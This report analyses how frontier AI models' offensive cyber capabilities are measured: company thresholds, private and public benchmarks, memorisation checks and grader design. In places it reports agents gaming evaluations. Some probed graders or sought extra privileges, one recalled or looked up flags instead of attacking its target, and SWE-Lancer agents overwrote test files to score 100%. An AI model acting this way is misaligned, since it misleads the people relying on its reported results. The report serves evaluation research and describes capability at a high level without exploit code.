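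Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several generations old, so its scores don't show what current models can do. But the Frontier Model Forum was still recommending the method, bottleneck assessment, in February 2026. The method also suits the threshold DeepMind was using in January 2026, which a model reaches if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

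Some evaluators start from a threshold that their organisation has already written down. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can, with no human involved, find unknown flaws and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many critical systems in real use that are hardened, meaning that their owners have added strong defences. The second is that the model can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened ..." when given only a broad goal.

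These conditions call for different tests. A high score on a benchmark of known flaws can't show that a model meets the zero-day condition, because the agent hasn't had to find anything. A low score is good reason to doubt that the model meets it, since a model that can't exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to exploit one it must discover. Direct evidence requires testing the model on current, well-defended software and confirming that the flaws are new and that the defences were on. Testing the condition about whole attacks requires a defended network where the agent must choose its own route to a distant goal.

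On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the threshold. It had combined evidence from public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert-led assessments. It had dropped CVE-Bench and its own CTF tasks, which it had used to assess High capability, because models had saturated them.

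| Evidence | Who can inspect the tasks | Astra's result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anyone | 100% | Turning known browser-engine flaws into exploits |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI describes it as public | 99.2% solved within four tries | Understanding programs without their source code |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | Exploiting mostly unknown flaws in single components |
| Expert-led assessments | OpenAI | Broke a browser and an operating system | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened software |
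| Irregular's private suites | Irregular | Found zero-days, but no success on fully hardened targets | Real software and long attacks |

The expert-led assessments come closest to the zero-day condition. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code, working copies of the software and ordinary research tools. Astra could also use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and,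 within 12 hours, built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can do what the zero-day condition describes, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" systems. OpenAI's experts report two targets. Irregular also reports zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two results may differ because OpenAI let Astra use the web, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. They may also define "hardened" differently. The Frontier Model Forum notes little agreement on what counts as good security practice in these thresholds.

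OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met, but its summary of the finding closely follows the wording of the zero-day condition. Even allowing for the misconfigured router, AISI's later Zero Energy result is more direct evidence about whole attacks than anything in the table except Irregular's tests of long attacks.

OpenAI was probably right not to wait until Astra had broken more targets, because a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards should err on the early side. To show that Astra could break ten hardened systems instead of two, the company would have had to let it find many more zero-days in critical software while still applying the weaker safeguards.

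Anthropic based its judgement of Mythos Preview on similar expert work on real software, but had no equally hard benchmarks to report alongside it. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, it had harder benchmarks as well. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's threshold as of January 2026 was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". This covers a model that helps a human attacker as well as one that works alone. Testing properly for such help requires a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with only a search engine or existing tools. None of the tests in the table does this. Two companies could run the same benchmarks on the same model and still reach different verdicts, because their thresholds set different criteria.

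### Who builds the tests

In-house teams have the best access. They can test unfinished models, remove safeguards and base tasks on systems that outsiders never see, as OpenAI did for Sandbox Bench. They also have the most to gain or lose from the result.

Contractors bring security expertise that a developer may lack, and they can run the same challenges on models from several developers. Irregular sorts its challenges into three types: exploiting vulnerabilities, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. DeepMind's 2025 paper uses the same three types and describes its difficulty levels in nearly the same words, so Irregular was probably one of the outside organisations that helped build DeepMind's challenges. If so, one company has shaped the private tests of at least two major developers. That could make their results easier to compare, but a mistake in Irregular's approach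 could also affect both.

Governments can use information that companies don't have, including classified intelligence about attacks. AISI publishes results from its private tests in some detail, but the United States has chosen a more secretive arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development meets the definition.

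The Federal Register text gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) 60 days to do this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline at 1 August. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the voluntary framework was complete. A White House official had told reporters that the government met its deadline and was discussing next steps. The official's statement was about the framework, so it is weaker evidence that the classified benchmark was ready.

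Another part of the government may also be publishing less about AI capabilities. Citing unnamed sources, Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues against the classified process. Companies that take part will presumably learn their own scores, but the public and many of the security professionals who protect critical infrastructure will not see them. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Academics and smaller companies cannot find out what the threshold is or whether the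 NSA applies it consistently.

Hickok also argues for secrecy on the grounds that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. That is a good reason to keep the tasks secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the general form of the threshold or the names of the models that crossed it. OpenAI published both for Astra without revealing any exploits.

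### What a private test costs

The main drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't audit its tasks the way Ding and Wu audited CyberGym's. Private tests have faults too. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI retired one of its private biology tests partly because a variable's name gave away how many of the options were correct. OpenAI caught the mistake by reading the models' transcripts, which outsiders didn't have.

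DeepMind's paper shows how this limits readers. According to its summary, Gemini solved none of the 12 hard challenges, but its list of successful challenges includes a hard one that the model solved in 10% of attempts. A minimum success rate for counting a challenge as solved can't explain the difference, because the four medium challenges counted as solved appear to include one with a rate of only 5%. Either the label or the count is probably wrong. The error is small, but anyone could quickly resolve it if the benchmark were public.

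OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system attack have a similar problem. *Path to Astra* says Astra combined several flaws into one attack, while the system card says it found several flaws but used one of them to complete the exploit. Chaining flaws is generally harder than using one, so the difference matters to anyone judging Astra's skill. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the details for now, but outsiders can't tell which account is right until it releases them.

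Private tests also tend to be small, because experts have to write or verify each task. Astra solved 10 of Sandbox Bench's 22 challenges, or 45%. If those challenges were a random sample of similar software, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 27% to 65%. The gap between Astra's ten successes and Sol's one is still hard to explain by chance. The result for egress proxies, one success in three, provides almost no evidence about proxies in general.

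Small samples cause more trouble when some tasks count for more than others. In May 2026 Anthropic ran an updated version of SCONE-bench with only 12 smart-contract exploits and scored each model by how much money it could steal in a simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of its lead to being the only model to exploit every contract. With 12 tasks scored in dollars, one or two valuable contracts can account for most of the difference between models.

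Results from different developers are also hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in their safety documents. Only two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, appear in more than one company's documents, and SWE-bench Verified tests fixing ordinary software bugs, not hacking. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that even the public evidence overlapped very little. Private tests make comparison harder because rivals can't run them. Even on the same CTF tasks, developers use different tools and prompts to get the best results from their models, and there is no standard for this.

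A developer that writes its own test has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the tasks, the time allowed and what result counts as worrying. In the DeepMind study, the agent could run only 30 commands per attempt, and the researchers concluded from those results that Gemini could not carry out an end-to-end attack. Nothing suggests that they chose the limit to get a reassuring result, but a developer could do so, and readers who saw only the score wouldn't know.

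Developers can have an incentive to report high scores as well as low ones. A finding of dangerous capability can slow a model's progress, as when OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. But the same finding also advertises the model to customers who want it for defence. Readers should therefore be cautious about a developer's alarming results as well as its comforting ones.

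### Remedies and their limits

Developers have tried to make private results more credible by having someone else run a test. In Irregular's work on Astra, for example, no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI published this finding although it counts against OpenAI's conclusion that the model warranted the Critical designation, which makes the rest of the account more believable. However, Irregular works with the developers whose models it tests, its tasks are also private, and the results appeared in OpenAI's own document. An outside run reduces the risk that a developer has fooled itself, but it does less to help a reader who doesn't trust either company.

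A developer can also release a test after using it. Anthropic published the SCONE-bench tasks and code with its results in May 2026, so others can look for faulty tasks and repeat the runs. Publishing tasks risks contamination, so this approach works best for an evaluator who can keep producing new ones. It also works only once the tasks are safe to publish, which for Sandbox Bench depends on how quickly other people fix their software.

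Another option is to publish the method and keep the tasks private, as DeepMind did. Readers can then judge whether the attack chains are realistic, whether the bottlenecks make sense and whether 30 commands were enough, and other evaluators can build their own version. But neither group can tell whether a particular challenge was broken or whether the "hard" ones were really hard. The evaluator can help by also publishing the number of tasks and attempts, the limits on each attempt, and a few retired tasks with full transcripts. Readers could check this material, though it wouldn't prove that the remaining tasks are sound.

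Custom evaluations make it hard to compare models from different developers, and this drawback is the hardest to remove. Cheng and colleagues argue that the field needs more difficult public benchmarks written by people with deep expertise, and they cite ExploitBench and ExploitGym as examples to follow. Academic groups led the work on ExploitGym, and security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed. The companies being judged were therefore involved, but no single company controlled the test, and outsiders can examine the result. An evaluator with a private test can get some of the same benefit by also running one current public benchmark under its standard settings. If the model's public score is far from what others report, something may be wrong with the evaluator's setup, and the private score deserves less trust until someone finds out why.

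## Checking whether a score reflects memorised answers

A model can do well on a public benchmark because it has already seen the answers. Outsiders can't search a developer's training data, so they have to check for this indirectly, either by changing the tasks or by studying how the model reached each answer. When OpenAI replaced the vulnerabilities used in ExploitBench with newer ones, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%. The newer test also differed in other ways, so memorisation may not account for the whole drop.

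### How answers reach a model

For an N-day flaw, the maintainers publish a patch and an advisory. The patch often comes with a test that triggers the flaw, and researchers may later publish a complete exploit. Write-ups of CTF tasks may include the flag.

What counts as a memorised answer depends on what the agent gets at the start. At Level 1 of CyberGym, the agent doesn't get the patch, so remembering it would help. ExploitBench includes the patch in the task, so it would help most to remember how someone exploited the flaw.

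Benchmark builders can themselves make answers public. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) write that they posted the transcripts of all runs by publicly available models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. This lets others check the results, but a transcript of a successful run is also a worked solution. The risk was small at first because only one of those models managed to run code of its own choosing, and it did so on only one flaw.

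In August 2026 a user named shirman posted *ExploitBench Complete Answers*, an unofficial file of purported solutions to all 41 tasks, on the same site. The page warns that exposing a model to the file can invalidate the model's results, but the warning won't stop an automated crawler from collecting the file. The file most likely appeared too late to be in Astra's training data, since OpenAI treats flaws disclosed from June 2026 onwards as later than Astra's knowledge cutoff. It therefore probably doesn't explain Astra's score, but it is a bigger problem for later models, which could be trained on it.

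An agent with web access can also look up an answer during the test. This inflates the score as contamination does, even if the answer wasn't in the training data. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, CTFusion, in which web search raised an agent's score on CTF tasks from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the flags the agent submitted came from public solutions. Testers can prevent this by cutting off internet access, but the model can still use answers it has already learned.

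### Recalling a solution and knowing a technique

Human exploit developers legitimately learn from published exploits. A model has learned a reusable technique if it knows how a certain class of flaw usually gives an attacker control, but not if it can only reproduce one published exploit. Lee and Brumley say the agents they observed relied on such techniques. In the more reliable runs, the agent read the patch, worked out which assumption in the code had failed, and built its attack on that failure.

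Their grader also runs each submission three times, with memory rearranged and new secret values each time, so a memory address copied from a write-up will fail. An audit found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none of them earned credit. That number doesn't measure memorisation, because some of the addresses were guesses.

Lee and Brumley claim only that their grader doesn't reward memorisation, not that they have ruled it out. Even that claim is too strong, because many exploits work out the addresses they need while they run, and a model that had memorised such an exploit could pass all three rounds.

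The public exploits for the flaw CVE-2023-6702 worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the author of the original exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique, so Mythos Preview is unlikely to have copied it.

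OpenAI's system card describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit CVE-2023-6702, then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its own code. Astra still had to build a working attack, so this wasn't pure copying. But ExploitBench gives full credit for code execution, apparently whichever flaw makes it possible, so Astra could get full marks for a flaw it had failed to exploit. This can happen with any benchmark built on old software, because an old version contains all the flaws found in it since.

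### Astra's scores on old and new flaws

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Astra scored 39.0% on an internal version, which uses 20 high-severity V8 flaws that OpenAI dates to between June and August 2026.

The announcement's main table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on the internal version, but according to a footnote, that figure is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. (A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool.) The model scored 11.5% at similar settings "when hitting fewer limits". The higher score is the better estimate of its ability, although OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra's run also hit fewer limits.

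| Test | What the score measures | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Progress towards code execution, pooled over five attempts | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Internal version, 20 flaws | Rate of code execution | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 |

The two models look fairly close on the public test, but Astra succeeds more than three times as often on the new flaws. That ratio is uncertain. It would be 7.1 with the 5.5% figure, and 2.7 with the 31.5% that OpenAI gives for Astra in an appendix added to the system card on 22 September. OpenAI does not explain the change. With any of these figures, Astra's relative lead is larger on the new flaws than on the public test, partly because it couldn't score above 100% there.

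### Other explanations for the fall

Astra's score fell by 61 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 67. If contamination alone caused these falls, most of each model's public score would come from memorised answers. The main reason to doubt this is that the two tests are scored differently.

On the public test, OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and counts the flaw as fully solved if any attempt achieves code execution. If it had scored the 20 new flaws this way, counting only full successes, every result would be a multiple of 5%. None of the published figures is, so the internal score is probably an average over repeated attempts.

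The change in scoring could explain almost all of Astra's fall or none of it, depending on how its successes are spread across the flaws. If a model had a 39% chance of solving each flaw on each attempt, it would solve about 92% of them at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.61⁵). If it always solved the same 39% of flaws and never solved the others, it would still score 39%. By the first calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% could become as much as 46%, which would reduce the ratio between the models to 2.0.

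The public score also includes partial credit for steps towards code execution. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model in the same family, scored 43.4% on the public test and zero on the internal one. A model that often got partway to code execution but never finished would get the same two scores, so the gap is not clear evidence of memorisation.

The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI warns that some may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Astra's perfect score on the 41 public tasks shows that code execution is possible in all of them. The flaws in those tasks come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, a list whose name suggests that people had already exploited at least some of them.

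The targets also differ. The public benchmark runs V8 outside the browser, while the internal one also uses official Chrome releases for Linux, which may have stronger defences. In addition, 20 tasks are too few for a precise score, and Astra's true success rate on flaws like these could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. The small sample can't explain a fall from 100%, but it is another reason not to put much weight on the ratio of 3.4.

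The result on new flaws is therefore better evidence of Astra's skill than the 100% is, but it doesn't show how much of the 100% came from memory. At least some of it probably did, given the case of CVE-2023-6702. Astra also leads GPT-5.6 Sol where memorised answers are unlikely to help. SRE-Bench, for example, uses 19 privately developed programs, and Astra solved 88.0% of its tasks on the first attempt, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

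### A comparison that would separate the causes

The scoring problem is the easiest to fix. OpenAI could report the rate of code execution per attempt on both sets, presumably from runs it already has. It could also run both sets against the same kind of target.

Separating difficulty from memory is harder. The obvious control, a model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public, would probably fail almost every task in both sets, because the public set goes back to at least 2023 and a model that old would be too weak.

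A better approach is to wait for the next model. Suppose OpenAI builds a second set in the same way from flaws disclosed between September and November 2026, and Astra's successor has training data up to the end of August. Astra has seen neither set, so any gap between its two scores reflects a difference in difficulty. The successor may have seen answers to the June–August set only, so the gap between its scores reflects that difference plus any effect of memorised answers.

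If Astra scored 39% on the older set and 35% on the newer one, while its successor scored 75% and 55%, about 4 points of the successor's 20-point gap would be due to difficulty and the other 16 probably to memory. With 20 tasks in each set, random error could easily be that large, so the comparison would need more tasks or several rounds. The comparison would also fail if either model scored close to 0% or 100%, where a difference in difficulty might not show.

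### Smart contracts newer than every model

Anthropic made a similar comparison with SCONE-bench, its test on smart contracts. In the original study, Anthropic ran ten models on all 405 contracts, and together they exploited 207, or 51.11%. Of the 34 contracts that attackers first exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the models exploited 19, or 56%, according to CyberInsider.

The success rate didn't fall on the newer contracts, which suggests that memorised attacks contributed little to the overall result. But this comparison has the same weakness as the ExploitBench one. If the newer contracts were easier, that could have hidden an effect of memorisation, and 34 contracts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

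For the May 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues used only exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the comparison. If the stated cutoffs are accurate, none of the models had these attacks in its training data. A single date is better than a separate one for each model because all the models then face the same unseen tasks. Each model had eight tries at each contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts. Of the other models, only Claude Opus 4.7 exploited the truebit contract, and none exploited the makina contract.

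This strict rule left the new test very small. The original had more than 30 times as many contracts. The strongest model had already solved every task in the new test.

### Tracing where each flag came from

Another way to check a score is to keep the old tasks and examine how the agent solved them. In August 2026, Milner and colleagues published a study of six models' attempts at 240 CTF tasks from four collections, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For each flag, the researchers looked for where it first appeared in the transcript and checked whether the agent had attacked the target before then.

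| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack, and the flag appeared afterwards | 72.9% |
| It worked the flag out by reasoning, and a human confirmed this | 10.9% |
| The flag was exposed, so no attack was needed | 14.3% (151 flags) |
| It recalled the flag or looked it up | 1.6% (17 flags) |
| It guessed the flag, or the source was some other leak or unclear | 0.3% (3 flags) |

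The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags that the researchers call unsupported. Most of these come from badly designed tasks, not contamination. In the task robust_cbc, for example, the flag was in plain view, and all six models read it without carrying out the intended attack. The tester has to fix such tasks, because new tasks with the same mistake would be no better.

Recall was rare, but it did occur in an InterCode-CTF task that required DeepSeek V4 Pro to download and run a program. After every download failed, the model called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag from memory. In a Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found the competition organisers' public repository and read the flag in their write-up. A grader that only compares strings would count both as successes, although neither model accessed its target.

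The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on the CTFTiny collection to 31.0% on Cybench. The Cybench figure may not apply to other evaluators' runs. The agents typically recovered only about 36% of Cybench's flags, months after Anthropic had called the benchmark saturated, so connection failures or the study's limit of $3 per attempt may have held them back.

When the researchers counted only flags that followed an attack, the models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6% and their ranking changed. This count is too strict for some tasks because it also excludes flags that a model legitimately worked out by reasoning.

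Language models did most of the sorting, but researchers rechecked a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine, and with 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without one. The team also tried a shortcut, searching for suspicious keywords in the command that revealed the flag. It picked out 28.2% of the well-supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. The same command can be genuine analysis in one run and a lucky find in another, so someone has to examine the steps before it.

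The 1.6% is a minimum for the effect of memory, because an agent that remembers the method from a write-up and carries it out will appear with the genuine attacks in the first row of the table. Astra's use of CVE-2024-0517 would probably count as genuine too. Tracing therefore works best against memorised flags, a problem that a tester can also reduce by generating a new flag for every run, as ExploitGym does. It is much less effective against memorised exploits, for which a tester still needs new tasks.

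### Fresh tasks don't stay fresh

The 20 flaws in OpenAI's test were new to Astra, but they may not be new to a model trained on data from the autumn of 2026. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent this, because the patches and advisories are public. Privately written programs like those in SRE-Bench can stay new to models for longer, until someone publishes them or their solutions.

The evaluator therefore has to keep rebuilding the set. Lee and Brumley's script makes this easier for V8 by creating most of a task from the flaw's identifier. Someone still has to choose suitable flaws and check that the tasks work. At CVE-Bench's rate of 5 to 24 person-hours per flaw, a new set of 20 would take 100 to 480 person-hours.

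Scores on a new set also aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. If Astra's successor scored 45% on flaws from September to November, comparing that with Astra's 39.0% would show very little, because the new flaws might be easier. The evaluator would have to run Astra on the new set as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* makes this kind of comparison with FrontierCyber, a private test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra ran on the same snapshot, and success on its hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra. Repeating this with each new snapshot means paying to test the older models again, and it only works while their developers keep them available.

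## Building the environment and the grader

Building a cybersecurity task involves packaging the target, deciding what the agent starts with and writing a grader, and each choice affects the score. *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym*, both from May 2026, test whether an agent can turn a known flaw into an exploit, but they differ greatly in their targets and grading. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in one program, the V8 engine, and checks for up to 16 separate capabilities on each flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 898 flaws from many programs and records only whether the agent succeeded.

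### Packaging a flaw as a task

Each ExploitBench task is a container with V8's source code from just before the patch, the patch itself, a short description, and prebuilt copies of the vulnerable and fixed programs. The agent can freely change and rebuild the source. It submits a file to the grader, which returns a list of the capabilities that the file demonstrated. The agent can submit as often as its turns allow, and it keeps credit for every capability it has demonstrated. V8's defences are on, as in the released browser.

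In ExploitGym, 520 tasks come from open-source projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch by default. The target runs in a separate container or virtual machine and holds a random flag that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. In the main runs, the agent had two hours and the standard defences were off.

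Wang, Schiller and colleagues did a good deal of work to turn bug reports into fair tasks. They rebuilt OSS-Fuzz's programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped any exploit at its first memory error. They left out programs that run scripts with access to system commands, because an agent could have read the flag there without exploiting anything, and they removed similar functions from the V8 test program. They kept 185 of 403 candidate V8 flaws.

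Some of the open-source flaws had no known triggering input, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote inputs for them and the researchers checked these by hand. This may bias that part of the benchmark towards flaws that Claude models understand, since a flaw was kept only if Opus 4.6 had triggered it.

### What ExploitBench's safeguards prevent

ExploitBench lets the agent rebuild V8, but its grader runs each submission on copies that the agent can't modify. If the grader used the agent's copy, the agent could remove a security check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of weakness in SWE-Lancer, a test of programming skill, where an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing any tasks.

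The grader checks whether a submission triggers the flaw by running it on both the vulnerable and fixed programs, as CyberGym's does. An input that crashes both by using up all the memory therefore gets no credit. The two versions come from immediately before and after the patch, so there are few other changes between them that could let an input pass by triggering an unrelated flaw, as some did in CyberGym.

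For the more advanced capabilities, the grader sets a fresh random challenge. It might put a secret number in memory that the submission shouldn't be able to read, then check whether the submission can report it. The submission has to pass all three randomised rounds, which rules out lucky guesses and copied addresses. The results travel through a separate channel, so a submission can't pass by printing a fake success message.

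The three-round rule penalizes unreliable exploits. If an exploit works 80% of the time and the rounds are independent, it passes all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The agent can submit it again, though, which makes the rule less strict.

In early prototypes, a submission could also cheat by reading the grader's secrets from disk or by exiting with a code that looked like a crash. Lee and Brumley disabled the functions that made both cheats possible.

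The last safeguard is to fix the versions of supporting software, because a container built next year might otherwise include newer ones, which could change how the flaw behaves. Lee and Brumley did this for every dependency they identified. OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, had no such protection against changes to the live websites it used. Zhu and colleagues found that these changes had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's score on them by 28 percentage points.

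The audit that caught submissions with fixed memory addresses covered 615 runs. It also found 19 attempts to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges and two attempts to write outside the permitted folder, all of which the safeguards blocked. The audit probably left out the Claude models, including Mythos Preview, whose results matter most, because 615 is exactly the number of main-condition runs by the five models from companies other than Anthropic (5 models × 41 flaws × 3 runs).

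### What graded tiers reveal

Lee and Brumley arrange the 16 capabilities in five tiers, with tier 1 at the top. The table covers four of the nine models and shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs.

| Stage | How the grader checks it | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: run the faulty code | Records which lines ran | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
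| Tier 4: trigger the flaw | Compares vulnerable and fixed programs | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Tier 3: gain some control inside V8's sandbox | Random challenges | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Tier 2: gain some control outside the sandbox | Random challenges | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: redirect the program | Random destination | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: run code of the agent's choosing | An action with a random label | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

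A pass/fail test of code execution would have given all eight publicly available models zero in this condition. The tiers show that Gemini 3.1 Pro often gained some control inside the sandbox, while Kimi K2.6 never did. They also show that the sandbox stopped every public model except GPT-5.5, which got past it on two flaws. V8's developers can use these results to see which defence is stopping the models, and a model's developer gets some warning before the first complete exploit.

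Lee and Brumley's claim that public models routinely triggered the flaws is fair for GPT-5.5 but not for Claude Haiku 4.5, which triggered only 5 of the 41. The lower tiers are easier than they seem because the agent has the patch and any test that came with it. Evaluators learn almost nothing from whether a model reached the faulty code, since every model did so on at least 38 flaws.

The tiers aren't always in order of difficulty. Flaws in V8's compiler rarely cause a crash, even when the agent has reached them correctly. In one successful run, Mythos Preview gained control of memory inside the sandbox before it produced the crash that counts towards tier 4.

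It is therefore better to read the results by tier than to add them up. Epoch AI plots the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates. Since code execution is only one of the 16, an agent could in principle score 94% on this measure without running its own code.

Partial credit is harder to award when a program can't check the intermediate steps. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten CTF challenges and used public write-ups to divide each solution into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting into the machine. In preliminary tests no agent captured a final flag, so a pass/fail score would have shown no difference between them. With checkpoints, the models' average scores in the main tests ranged from 5% to 35%.

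The checkpoints follow one route to the solution, so an agent that found a shortcut could miss several of them and score worse than one that got stuck halfway along the expected route. The researchers saw no alternative routes in the runs they checked by hand, but stronger models may be more likely to find them.

### Captured flags and intended flaws

ExploitGym's flag shows that an agent gained access it shouldn't have had, but not which flaw it used. A second agent therefore reads the record of each successful attack and judges whether it used the intended flaw. The main results count only the attacks judged to have used it.

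| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

There is a good case for counting Mythos Preview's other 69 captures, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw let them into a server. An agent that finds its own way in may have shown more skill than the task required. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues read a selection of these attempts, they found the agent had usually found a more useful flaw near the one it was given. Sometimes it judged the given flaw unexploitable and searched the program for others. The researchers regard this as an important sign of capability.

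But they leave these captures out of the main score, also for good reasons. The targets are old versions of software, so the agent may have remembered a flaw that has since become public. If each model can attack a different flaw, the models are no longer doing the same task. A security team that wants to know how urgently to fix a particular flaw also learns little from an attack that used a different one. And because the 520 open-source tasks come from only 161 projects, the captures may overlap, since one easy flaw could have produced flags in several tasks.

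The 157 is the better measure of how well Mythos Preview can exploit a flaw that someone gives it. A developer deciding how dangerous the model is should look at the 226, because an attacker could use any of those routes. Separate counts of the flaws the agent discovered and those it might have remembered would help, but the paper doesn't give them. A tester could estimate them by checking whether each flaw was public before the model's training cutoff.

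The choice also changes the gap between models. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% when only intended flaws count, but by 8% when all captures count. Part of either lead could come from differences in setup. Cheng and colleagues write that all models ran with identical prompts, but Wang, Schiller and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file.

### Programs, models and experts as graders

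A program is usually the best grader when it can check the outcome directly. It costs little to run, and the agent can't influence it with a persuasive explanation. It should also grade the same outcome the same way each time. This matters to Lee and Brumley partly because developers may use benchmark scores to train models, and inconsistent grades would add noise to the training.

A grading program recognises only the outcomes its author anticipated. ExploitBench's test for code execution, for example, requires the agent's code to run in a particular part of V8. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that this excludes some working exploits and that other software would need a different test. ExploitGym's flag allows more kinds of attack and works for many target programs, but it can't show how closely an attack resembles one on a real browser.

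Lee and Brumley argue that their graders don't need a separate check on which flaw the agent used, but grading code execution seems to require one, since Astra apparently could get full credit on one task by exploiting a different flaw. Deciding which flaw an agent used generally means reading the exploit, and at this scale a model should do that.

In ExploitGym, model judges did well at checking whether an attack had used the intended flaw. Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 successful attacks and excluded one that neither could decide. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the human verdict on all 58 that remained, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 56. The Claude judge wrongly accepted two attacks that had used an unrelated flaw.

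Both judges then reviewed 313 captures by the other five models. They agreed on 294, and humans decided the remaining 19. Only the Claude judge reviewed the captures from the runs that Anthropic carried out, 226 by Mythos Preview and 36 by Opus 4.6. In the expert-labelled sample, this judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that had used another flaw. If it wrongly accepted the same share of such attacks by Mythos Preview, about 5 of that model's 157 successes would be mistakes. The sample is small, but even an error rate of about 23%, near the top of the plausible range, would mean roughly 20 mistakes and leave Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5, which had 120 successes.

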